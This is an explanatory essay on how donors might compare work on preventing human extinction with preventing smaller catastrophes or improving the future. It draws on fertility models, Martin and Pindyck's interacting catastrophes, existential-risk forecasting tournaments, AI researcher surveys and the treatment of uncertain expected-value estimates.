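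Tractability and the size of each risk no longer affect the comparison, but the general level of extinction risk does, because it determines how long humanity will last after a recovery. In Ord's constant-risk model, suppose a catastrophe halves the population, and with it the value of each century, for *k* centuries before a full recovery. The ratio is then 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ, which is also the chance that humanity dies out within *k* centuries. If recovery takes two centuries, the ratio is 0.36 when the extinction risk *r* is 20% a century and 0.004 when it is 0.2%. Preventing extinction is about 250 times better than preventing the smaller catastrophe at the lower risk but less than three times better at the higher one, so a higher estimate of extinction risk weakens the case for concentrating on preventing extinction.

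### Would the population recover?

If half of all people died and nothing else changed, each survivor would have twice as much land and machinery to work with. Wages and wealth would rise, as they seem to have for ordinary Europeans after the Black Death. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of how this would affect births.

| Model of fertility | Effect of a catastrophe that kills people but spares capital | Long-term value ratio |
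|---|---|---|
| Social norms fix family size | Families stay the same size, so the loss is permanent | 1 |
| Malthusian | Survivors have more resources and larger families until numbers return to the old limit | Below 1 |
| Barro–Becker | Survivors can afford more children, but higher wages make time spent on children more costly | Below 1 if fewer than 13% die, above 1 if more do |

Alexandrie and Eden use the Barro–Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, with conventional values, such as a time cost of 16% of a parent's working hours for each child. After a small catastrophe, the extra wealth matters more than the cost of time, and the population partly recovers. After a large one, the cost of time matters more, so survivors have fewer children and the original loss grows. The ratio peaks at just under 2.4 for a catastrophe that kills about 35% of people, which would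 make preventing it more than twice as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

A ratio of 2.4 means that killing 35% of people would eventually leave the population more than 80% smaller. It is hard to believe that the population would fall by roughly another three quarters after the catastrophe because wages were high, and that no government or change in customs would stop it. Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that some catastrophes might have a ratio above 1, and they warn against reading more into the calibration.

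Only the Malthusian model reliably produces a recovery, and economists mostly consider it irrelevant to modern births because fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. It could become relevant again if high-fertility groups grew until resources ran short, or if AI allowed machine labour to expand until it reached limits on energy or land. But Geruso and Spears (2025), in *Depopulation and Longtermism*, think a future in which people worldwide have too few children to replace themselves is at least as likely as any other. If that continued until extinction, a catastrophe that killed half of humanity would roughly halve the number of people still to be born, and the ratio would be 1.

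Over a very long future, though, a ratio near 1 requires the loss to be almost perfectly permanent. Suppose the gap in population shrinks by 1% every 25-year generation. The total loss is then equivalent to about 2,500 years at the reduced level. If humanity lasts a million years, the ratio is about 0.0025. If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, the ratio is about 0.85, because humanity probably won't last long enough for the gap to close. People who expect a very long future therefore have good reason to prioritize preventing extinction, unless they are confident that the population would never recover.

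The lasting damage also depends on the kind of catastrophe. If a nuclear war killed half of all people and destroyed half of the world's capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before. With constant returns to scale, meaning that half the workers with half the machines produce half as much, wages would not change. Parents would then have no economic reason to change the size of their families, so the population would stay halved and the ratio would be 1, even in the Barro–Becker model. For this to happen in the Malthusian model, the war would also have to destroy half of all natural resources, as Alexandrie notes in a summary of the chapter. The lasting damage from a war or an asteroid might therefore be larger or smaller than that from a pandemic with the same death toll, because a pandemic does not destroy capital.

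### A permanent life for $45,000

By the same reasoning, saving a life and adding the capital that one more person needs would enlarge the population permanently. Alexandrie and Eden put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about $5,000. They estimate the capital from world GDP, which is about $12,000 per person. Around a third of that, $4,000, is income from capital. If capital has to earn 10% a year, half to cover wear and half as interest, $4,000 of income requires $40,000 of capital. Adding the $5,000 for nets brings the total to about $45,000.

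At this price, $1 billion adds about 22,000 people, or one part in 360,000 of the world's population. If the addition lasts forever, it increases the total future population by the same proportion, which is worth as much as an absolute cut in extinction risk of one in 360,000. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion spent on pandemics cuts the risk by only one in 550 million. Alexandrie and Eden therefore find that their package saves over 1,000 times as many lives per dollar as work on pandemics.

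They do not compare the package with Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI, which is one in 100,000 per $1 billion, about 3.6 times the package's. But if social norms fix family size, the capital is unnecessary, and nets alone would enlarge the future by one part in 40,000 per $1 billion, which is more than the AI figure too.

Alexandrie and Eden call the package unconventional and perhaps politically impractical, and offer it only to illustrate that other uses of money may rival preventing extinction. The case for it assumes that the Barro–Becker model holds indefinitely, although cloning or copying minds into computers could transform how people reproduce. The new capital must also belong to the people whose lives the nets save, and it must come from money that somebody would otherwise have consumed.

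Another problem is that the calculation multiplies a permanent gain by 10²⁴ future lives, when estimates that large usually assume that only resources will limit the population. In that case the Malthusian model applies, and saving a life today makes no difference to the population once humanity reaches that limit. The package could still be valuable in futures where humanity never reaches the limit, but those futures probably contain far fewer people.

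In the Malthusian model, a donor could enlarge the future by increasing resources instead. Preventing the permanent loss of farmland has a ratio of 1 if farmland limits the population. Alexandrie and Eden also consider the expansion of the universe, which puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of range for each year that humanity delays settling other galaxies. Starting a year earlier is therefore worth as much as an absolute cut in extinction risk of about one in five billion. At the price of the Spaceguard Survey, that cut would cost about $40 million, and it is hard to see how anybody could bring intergalactic settlement forward by a year for so little.

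### Do governments divide their budgets well?

The long-term value ratio is a good guide only if policymakers have already divided spending so that an extra dollar benefits people alive today equally, whichever danger it is spent on. Total spending can still be too low. If governments underfunded every danger to the same degree, λ would be higher, but the donor would rank causes the same way.

Governments don't equalise returns across the world. Bed nets save a life for about $5,000, while American regulators approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars per life saved. There is no sign that governments do so between catastrophes either. If only present people count, Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply that preventing extinction costs about $12,500 per life through work on AI and about $69 million per life through work on pandemics. Both figures rest on stipulated numbers, and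 the pandemic figure leaves out the smaller outbreaks that the same money would prevent, but policymakers have no better numbers for equalising returns.

In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) call existential risk extremely neglected, even if only Americans' self-interest counts, and support this with a calculation much like Shulman and Thornley's. Such calculations are good evidence that the total budget is too small, but weaker evidence about whether governments divide it well. Governments may well spend too small a share on preventing extinction, since voters remember floods and epidemics but have no experience of extinction.

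When budgets are badly divided, tractability matters to the comparison again. If a dollar spent against extinction is expected to save three times as many present lives as a dollar spent against a smaller catastrophe, the donor should multiply extinction's ratio of 1 by three. The result, 3, would exceed even the peak of 2.4 in the Barro–Becker calibration.

The formula also fails for dangers that governments spend nothing on. The ratio overstates the value of working on a danger if well-informed policymakers have chosen not to fund it because the first dollar would save too few people, and may understate it if they have never thought about the danger. Donors may also displace public money, because policymakers can spend less on something if they expect philanthropists to pay for it. Alexandrie and Eden set this complication aside and suggest that it matters less if the donor pays for advocacy.

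### One measure, several catastrophes

Any protection a donor can fund covers catastrophes of varying severity, not just those that kill exactly 35% of people. For example, a network that detects new pathogens early would help against mild epidemics, pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity and pandemics that kill everyone. The donor therefore needs the ratio of the long-run loss to the short-run loss that the whole network prevents.

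Suppose the network lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 10% of people by one percentage point, and the chance of extinction by 0.01 points. It then saves an expected 0.11% of present lives, 0.1 points of which come from the smaller pandemic. If the population would recover quickly from that pandemic, almost all the long-run benefit comes from the 0.01-point reduction in extinction risk, and the ratio is about 0.01/0.11, or 0.09. A charity could describe this network as protection against extinction, and a health ministry could describe it as ordinary preparedness. The ratios for measures that cover many severities will tend to differ less than the ratios for the catastrophes themselves, which makes it harder to show that either extinction prevention or ordinary preparedness is better.

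Refuges are an exception, since nearly all their value lies in preventing extinction, but that value depends on the survivors' descendants multiplying. If a refuge kept 10,000 people alive and social norms fixed family size at replacement level, the population would stay at 10,000. Anyone who rejects the usual case for prioritising extinction prevention because they think populations don't recover has the same reason to doubt the value of refuges.

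### Why averting one catastrophe affects the case for averting another

Alexandrie and Eden let the donor rank each danger separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can lead to the wrong choices when prevention costs enough to make society noticeably poorer.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at the same future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, and averting either one costs 35% of consumption today and at that date. Welfare at each date is −1 ÷ consumption, so losses hurt more when people are already poor.

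| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption at the later date | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Society would give up as much as 40% to avert one while the other remained, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. But the best choice is to avert exactly one, because after paying for that, society would give up only a third of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the cost.

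If society faced only one catastrophe, it would give up at most 33% to avert it and would do better to let it happen. A second potential catastrophe makes averting the first more valuable, because the second would leave people poorer and poorer people suffer more from a further loss. In Thorstad's calculations, background risk makes averting a catastrophe less valuable, because extinction from another cause would leave nobody to benefit.

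Choosing the best project first and then looking for the next best can also fail. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting a large catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it, while averting either of two smaller ones costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose the large one, but if it can avert any number, it should avert only the two smaller ones.

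Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real dangers, using rough and partly speculative estimates. Averting any one of them is worth more than it costs, but with moderate risk aversion the best policy is to avert all except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With stronger risk aversion, the best policy is to avert all except earthquakes, storms and bioterrorism.

Partial measures do relatively well in their model. With the risk aversion assumed in the two-catastrophe example, people who would give up 40% of consumption to eliminate a recurring danger would give up 25%, more than half as much, to halve its frequency.

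These results matter for governments considering very large programmes. In Jones's baseline, the optimal spending on AI risk is 15.8% of GDP a year, but this ignores all other catastrophes, and a country that spent that much would have less to spend on pandemics. For a donor with $1 billion, or for measures whose benefits are many times their costs, the interaction between catastrophes is too small to change much. Martin and Pindyck also treat catastrophes as losses of consumption, converting deaths into an equivalent loss, so their method doesn't extend easily to an event that ends consumption.

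### Improving the future instead of securing it

Preventing extinction and saving lives both give the future more people. A donor could instead try to improve future people's lives. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots humanity's value at each moment as a curve over time, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Preventing extinction makes the curve longer, while improving people's lives might raise it.

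MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that improving the future humanity will have if it survives deserves about as much attention as making survival more likely. He models the expected value of the future as roughly *S* × *F*. Surviving, *S*, is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless. Flourishing, *F*, is the expected value of the future if humanity does get through, as a share of the value of the best future it could feasibly achieve.

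MacAskill's illustration, which is close to his own view, sets *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%. Eliminating the risk would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. With *S* at 99% and *F* at 1%, the second gain would be 9,801 times the first. A higher risk narrows the gap, to a factor of nine if *S* is 50% and *F* is still 10%.

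The factor of 36 depends heavily on how good the best feasible future is. If that future turned out to be ten times better than MacAskill thought, and nothing else about the world changed, *F* would fall from 10% to 1% and the factor would rise from 36 to 396. No programme would become more valuable, because each would solve a smaller share of a larger problem.

It is more useful to compare changes of a definite size. If the chance of survival is 80%, making the future 1% better than it would otherwise be is worth as much as cutting extinction risk from 20% to 19.2%, a relative cut of 4%. If the risk is only 1%, the same improvement is worth about as much as eliminating the risk entirely.

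How long the improvement lasts matters as well. The next table uses Ord's constant-risk model.

| Change | *r* = 20% | *r* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% relative cut in risk, this century only | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |
| This century 1% better | 0.008*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 1% relative cut in risk in every century | 0.05*v* | 5*v* |
| Every century 1% better | 0.04*v* | 5*v* |

In this model, whether a change is permanent matters much more than whether it affects survival or quality. Permanent improvements are worth about a hundred times more at the lower risk, so people who think extinction is likely have less reason to work on the quality of the far future. If the danger is temporary, reducing this century's risk can be worth far more than the table shows, but permanent improvements are worth more too, since there are more centuries to improve.

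Rethink Priorities' 20 scenarios for risk and value can similarly be used to compare how much humanity would gain from a better path for value if the risk stayed the same. This comparison makes no assumption about tractability, and few programmes could move humanity from one path to another. Most would raise the path slightly for a while, so the donor still has to estimate the size of the change, how long it would last, what it would cost and whether it might backfire.

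Speeding up all progress equally is less promising. If humanity reaches every stage a year sooner but ends on the same date, it gains a year at its final level and loses a year at today's, however long the future lasts. Ord concludes that such advances struggle to compete with reducing existential risk unless value grows exponentially until the end. He thinks work on progress is more likely to compete if it changes humanity's direction by speeding up some areas relative to others.

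### Which is more tractable?

MacAskill and Trammell guess that poor use of the future is a problem about 100 times larger than extinction and 10 to 100 times more neglected. Most people want to survive, so governments will probably spend more on survival as the dangers become obvious, but hardly anyone worries about whether humanity will make good use of other star systems.

On those guesses, work on flourishing would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable than work on survival to be only equally good. MacAskill and Trammell also argue, much as Kwa does, that most problems people can work on at all fall within about a hundredfold range of tractability. Together, these claims would make work on flourishing at least ten times as cost-effective. But MacAskill and Trammell claim only that the two are of comparable priority, so they presumably don't trust the guesses that far. MacAskill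 calls tractability the strongest argument against his view.

Defenders of extinction risk reduction can argue that one organisation could carry out some measures alone, such as stockpiling protective equipment or funding research to make AI systems safe. Work on flourishing more often needs laws or treaties, for example on the rights of digital minds or the ownership of space, and some of it would face opposition from people who stand to lose. Defenders can also argue that because people already want to survive, a little advocacy might release large sums that they are willing to spend, whereas advocates for the far future must first persuade people to care.

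MacAskill and Trammell reply that we can rarely be certain a little-explored area is intractable, and that it is worth spending something to find out. They add that reducing risks from AI and engineered pathogens also looked hopeless a decade ago. They would sharply cut the estimated value of early work on some issues that arise late, such as space governance, but they think the value can remain high even after a 90% cut.

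They also argue that preventing a catastrophe tends to save a worse-than-average future. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk and an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average *F* is 10%. But a prevented catastrophe has a 95% chance of being in the badly run world, so the expected *F* of the future it saves is only 1.9%. Multiplying the averages would overvalue prevention about fivefold, for the same reason as in the example where the constant risk was either 20% or 0.1%.

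The size of this penalty depends on tractability, because the calculation assumes that a measure removes the same share of the risk in both worlds. But safety measures may need competent governments to carry them out, which would make them more effective in the well-run world. If a measure removed ten times as large a share of the risk there, the expected *F* of the future it saved would be about 7%, and most of the penalty would disappear. MacAskill and Trammell accept that the correlation could also run the other way. For example, if very efficient AI is possible, it may increase the danger and also make the best achievable future better.

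Defenders can also argue that extinction is irreversible, whereas a humanity that survives with mediocre institutions may improve them later. This is a strong reason to prioritize preventing extinction over work on problems that later generations could solve equally well. It is a weaker reason where decisions made soon could be permanent, as they might be if a small group used AI to seize power or if people built lasting AI systems with bad values. The areas MacAskill considers most promising include both dangers, and work on them may also lower the risk of extinction.

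Finally, preventing a catastrophe protects people alive today, whatever happens afterwards. MacAskill agrees that special obligations to the present generation generally favour work on survival. A programme to write fair rules for distant galaxies has no comparable benefit if its effects fade before anybody reaches those galaxies.

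## How much do errors in the estimates matter?

The case for preventing extinction depends on three numbers that nobody knows well: the size of the risk, how much spending reduces it, and how long humanity would last if it avoided extinction. Whether an error in one of them changes the conclusion depends on the model and on whether the other numbers are wrong too.

### Who estimated the risk, and how

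Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century is one person's judgement, which he reached while writing a book on the subject. The 19% median estimate for extinction came from participants at the 2008 Oxford conference, who were probably more worried about global catastrophes than most people.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was a more careful attempt. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, recruited 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years, and the rest were experts on particular dangers. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in groups made up only of superforecasters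 or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for further debate, and finally let everyone read the other groups' reasoning. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger who had put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33% asks whether he should lower his estimate.

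The gap between Ord and the superforecasters varies greatly between dangers. The superforecasters' medians below come from the online discussion of the announcement.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe in the next century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |

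Some of the difference arises because existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, but that can't explain why the ranking changes. Engineered pandemics are 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war on Ord's figures, but one-seventh as dangerous on the superforecasters' figures.

People also disagree more about the worst outcomes than about milder ones. Clancy quotes median forecasts of 4% from superforecasters and about 10% from experts that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. But he estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from new biotechnology 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a very bad pandemic would kill everyone, and past pandemics offer little evidence on that.

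### Why the forecasters didn't converge

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even though the organisers paid them to persuade each other. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Another thought written comments were a poor way to settle such complicated questions and would have preferred calls.

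Selection may explain part of the original gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement. A commenter also suggested that experts who agree to spend months arguing about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

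Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. If a general outlook influences all of someone's answers, adding up their estimates for separate dangers won't cancel out the errors.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a thousandfold effect would matter. Others suspected that the odds version had lowered the answers by giving very unlikely events as examples.

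### What AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers include far more people but require much less thought from each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered a general question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, but answers varied widely, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%.

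AI Impacts, the group behind these surveys, published a newer one in September 2026 from answers it collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. The median doubled, but the mean hardly moved. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. About 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

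Neither median is an estimate of risk per century, which the models require. The general question has no time limit and includes outcomes that leave people alive. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers randomly assigned different versions of the question, including one about the next hundred years, and all the medians in 2023 were 5% or 10%. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one particular wording.

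The same surveys ask when AI will reach various abilities. Those dates are not evidence about extinction, because when someone expects very capable AI to arrive doesn't determine how dangerous they think it will be. Respondents in 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task, and do so more cheaply, by 2042, compared with 2047 in the previous survey. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

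Large language models agree with each other much more closely. When Kauk put the general question to 241 of them, the median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo published surveys and other human writing, so their answers aren't independent. A donor who used this narrow range to measure uncertainty would greatly underestimate it.

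### Can a forecasting record settle it?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. These results therefore give no reason to prefer either the 1% or the 6% estimate. Participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates, but that is a different skill from predicting catastrophes.

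Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. Whether they also underestimated the danger depends on how closely it is tied to the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a separate expert panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, though some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. A forecaster who thinks faster progress increases the risk should raise her estimate when AI advances faster than she expected. But nobody has tested whether rapid progress makes such a catastrophe five times as likely, and a catastrophe of this kind need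 not cause extinction.

Even humanity's survival until 2100 would be only weak evidence about which estimate of extinction risk was right. Someone who had found 1% and 6% equally credible would then give the lower estimate a 51% probability of being correct, because survival was very likely under both.

### A hundredfold error in the risk

Suppose a donor believes that the risk is 20% a century when it is really 0.2%. If the risk is the same every century, the error doesn't affect how she values a relative cut this century, but she undervalues an absolute cut by a factor of 100. If this is the only dangerous century, she overvalues a relative cut by a factor of 100.

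This makes it hard to say which estimate of risk is conservative. Donors usually give that label to a low estimate because it seems to avoid exaggerating the value of prevention, and it does if the danger will end soon. But if the risk is constant and the absolute reduction is fixed, a low estimate exaggerates the value, and a high estimate is the conservative choice.

Disagreement about risk can also reverse a decision. Clancy asks whether society should want faster scientific progress, which brings health and wealth but may also help people create deadly viruses. If the new dangers can't end civilisation, the benefits outweigh the harms on both the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts. If extinction is possible, the two sets of forecasts lead to different conclusions. In one version of his model, the experts' forecasts imply that faster science does more harm than good if the long-run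 future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the superforecasters' figures to imply the same. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

When a programme's value is proportional to the risk, as it is if this is the only dangerous century, a donor can average the estimates she finds credible instead of choosing between them. If she finds 1% and Ord's one in six equally credible, her average is about 9%. Her programme is then worth about half as much as it would be if she were sure of Ord's figure, because she still gives that figure a 50% chance of being right. Averaging the estimates doesn't work under constant risk, as it didn't with Stern's and Ng's figures.

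### How errors multiply

The good done per dollar is the product of the risk, the relative tractability and the value of survival. Suppose a donor has a central estimate of each and is 90% sure that it is within a factor of ten of the truth. Suppose also that each quantity follows a lognormal distribution. Its logarithm then follows a bell curve, so the true value is as likely to be ten times the estimate as a tenth of it.

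Independent errors are seldom all in the same direction, so the product of three estimates is unlikely to be a thousand times too high even if each estimate could be ten times too high. The variances of the logarithms add, so the product's 90% interval is √3 times as wide on a logarithmic scale as the interval for one estimate. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten either way, the product is uncertain by a factor of 10^√3, or about 54, either way.

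The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times its median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. σ is 1.4 for one factor and 2.42 for the product, so the product's mean is about 19 times its median. If the median cost of saving a life is $100,000, there is a 5% chance that the cost is above $5.4 million and a 5% chance that it is below $1,900. The expected number of lives saved per dollar is 19 times the median number, so the programme costs about $5,300 per expected life saved. That is close to the cost of saving a life with malaria nets, even though there is only about an 11% chance that the programme's actual cost is below $5,000 per life.

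The mean depends mostly on the upper tail, because the good done could be many times larger than estimated but can't fall below zero. In this example, the lower half of the possibilities contributes less than 1% of the mean, while the best 5% contribute 78% and the best 1% contribute more than half. Nobody has data on the upper tail, yet changing it so that no outcome exceeds 54 times the median would cut the mean from 19 times the median to about 7.

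The lognormal curve is wrong at the top for some factors because it has no upper limit and they do. A probability can't exceed 100%, so a donor who starts from Ord's one in six can't have underestimated the risk by more than a factor of six. A programme also can't remove more than all of the risk. Estimates of how long humanity might last are less tightly limited, so the extreme upper tail often comes from the value of survival.

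### When the most dangerous problems are the hardest

The size of a risk and the share of it that a programme can remove may not be independent. AI, for example, may be very dangerous because it is hard to make safe. One weakness of drawing Jones's inputs separately was that it ignored this link. Suppose there is an equal chance that the risk is 20% and a programme removes 1% of it, or that the risk is 2% and the programme removes 10% of it. In both cases the programme lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying the average risk of 11% by the average reduction of 5.5% gives about 0.6 points, three times the right answer.

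The next table applies different correlations between the logarithms of risk and tractability to the three-factor example.

| Correlation | 90% interval, either way | Mean as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 50 |
| 0 | 54-fold | 19 |
| −0.5 | 26-fold | 7 |
| −1 | 10-fold | 2.7 |

A negative correlation makes both the uncertainty and the mean smaller, because a high risk then tends to come with a small reduction. The correlation could also be positive if a danger is large because people have neglected it. Cheap measures may then still be available, and the best case for a donor is a problem that is both serious and easy to reduce. How much she should value a programme therefore depends partly on why she thinks the risk might be high.

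In Ord's constant-risk model, the risk and the value of survival are also perfectly negatively correlated, so errors in them cancel out. If the donor knows the value of a century, tractability is the only uncertain factor left, and the 54-fold uncertainty shrinks to tenfold.

### Should donors take the expected value literally?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally, even if the estimates are unbiased. He treated an estimate as a measurement with some error. A donor should combine it with her prior, which is what she believed about similar programmes before seeing the estimate, and give the estimate less weight the rougher it is. So a claim that a charity is thousands of times better than other good charities should change her mind only slightly if it rests on guesses.

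On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, with 10¹⁴ future people, AI work saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as malaria nets. Suppose a donor's prior is that a programme is typically about as good as nets, with a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten, and that the estimate of 4,000 has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 54 of the true value. On a log scale, the variance of the error is three times that of the prior, so the estimate gets a quarter of the weight. The donor's new median is 4,000^(1/4), or about 8 times as good as nets. The table shows how this changes with the widths of the prior and the error.

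| Width of prior, either way | Error in estimate, either way | New median (nets = 1) | New mean (nets = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 54-fold | 8 | 17 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 63 | 100 |
| 100-fold | 54-fold | 110 | 610 |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 760 | 1,700 |

Here a rougher estimate makes the programme look worse, whereas in the earlier calculation more uncertainty raised the mean. The results differ because the interval in the earlier calculation represents everything the donor believes after considering all the evidence, while Karnofsky treats it as the error in one piece of evidence. A donor who puts a 54-fold interval around 4,000 and takes the mean concludes that the programme is 76,000 times as good as nets, but she has in effect assumed that she knew nothing about charities beforehand.

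Karnofsky used bell curves instead of lognormal ones, which shrink large estimates much more. If the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 leaves the donor at about 1.09. An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 leaves her at 1.01, so the larger estimate raises her expectation less. A bell curve this narrow makes a programme a hundred times better than average practically impossible. That may be a reasonable assumption for schools or clinics, but it is hard to make for every possible use of money.

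### Why the winner is usually overestimated

An analyst who picks the programme with the highest estimate will tend to overestimate its value, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten programmes are equally good and an analyst estimates each within a factor of ten, as before. The one with the highest estimate will typically look about eight times as good as it is, or about 38 times as good if the errors are 54-fold. It ranks first only because its estimate erred upward the most. Statisticians call this bias the optimiser's curse.

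When some estimates are much rougher than others, the option that ranks first will usually be one with a rough estimate. This is a concern for a donor who compares malaria nets, whose effects researchers have measured in trials, with a long list of ways to prevent extinction. Of the options still open in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison, AI work had by far the highest estimated cost-effectiveness and also the weakest evidence. We would expect this pattern if the estimate for AI work were too high, though the pattern doesn't show that it is.

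Rough estimates tend to rank too high. Shrinking each estimate toward the prior in proportion to its own error corrects for this, if the prior is right. Discounting every estimate by the same percentage would leave the roughest one at the top.

### Replies to the case for shrinking

The choice of prior is open to dispute. A prior drawn from ordinary charities describes programmes that help people alive today, none of which could have secured millions of years of future lives. Using their record to judge work on extinction therefore comes close to assuming that this work can't do so either. Someone who takes seriously the possibility that it can will choose a wider prior, which raises the mean in the table from 17 to 610.

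But the prior could also be too generous. Many plausible programmes achieve very little when somebody tests them, and a charity trying to prevent extinction gets almost no feedback to help it improve. If the donor's prior for such work is centred on a hundredth of the value of nets, with the same tenfold width and 54-fold error, the new mean is about half the value of nets, so she should buy nets. Donors with different priors can therefore still disagree after shrinking the same estimate, but they have to state what they expected before they saw it.

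Giving nothing to prevent extinction also depends on an estimate. A donor who spends everything on nets implicitly assumes that the next dollar spent on preventing extinction would do less good, which is a judgement about the same three factors. If she leaves extinction out because the numbers are too uncertain, she is in effect valuing that dollar at zero, which the evidence doesn't support either. This is a good reply to anyone who treats inaction as neutral, but it doesn't justify the figure of 4,000, since the donor can still compare nets with the shrunken estimate.

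### What is most worth finding out?

Information is valuable to a donor if it could change what she does. In the example where a life costs $100,000 at the median and $5,300 in expectation, she should buy nets, which save a life for $5,000, so $1 billion would save 200,000 lives. If she could first learn the exact value of one of the three factors, she would switch to preventing extinction whenever that value brought the expected cost below $5,000, and her expected total would rise by about 95,000 lives. Learning all three would add about 145,000. These are upper limits, because real research never gives exact answers, but a donor can still have good reason to pay for research on a programme she wouldn't yet fund. Both figures also depend on the programme being able to absorb the whole $1 billion at the same cost per life.

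If risk is constant, knowing its size would not help in deciding whether to reduce this century's risk by a fixed proportion. The next table shows which parameter matters most under each model.

| Model | Gain depends on | Most worth learning |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, relative cut this century | *f* × *v* | How large a share of the risk the money removes |
| Constant risk, absolute cut this century | *d* × *v* ÷ *r* | Long-run risk |
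| Constant risk, lasting relative cut | Roughly *f* × *v* ÷ *r* for a small permanent cut | How long the cut lasts, then long-run risk |
| Danger ends after several centuries | Length of the danger and the risk afterwards | When the danger ends and how safe the world becomes |
| Only people alive today count | *f* × *r* × lives now | Tractability and present risk |

If the danger is temporary, the size of the present risk can have little effect on the value of reducing it. Suppose the danger lasts five centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% a century. A 10% relative cut now is worth 6.6*v* if the present risk is 10%, 8.3*v* if it is 20% and 7.3*v* if it is 30%. A threefold error in the present risk therefore changes the value by at most about a quarter. If the later risk were 0.01%, the cut would be worth about ten times as much. Yet experts have spent far more effort on the present risk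 than on how the danger might end.

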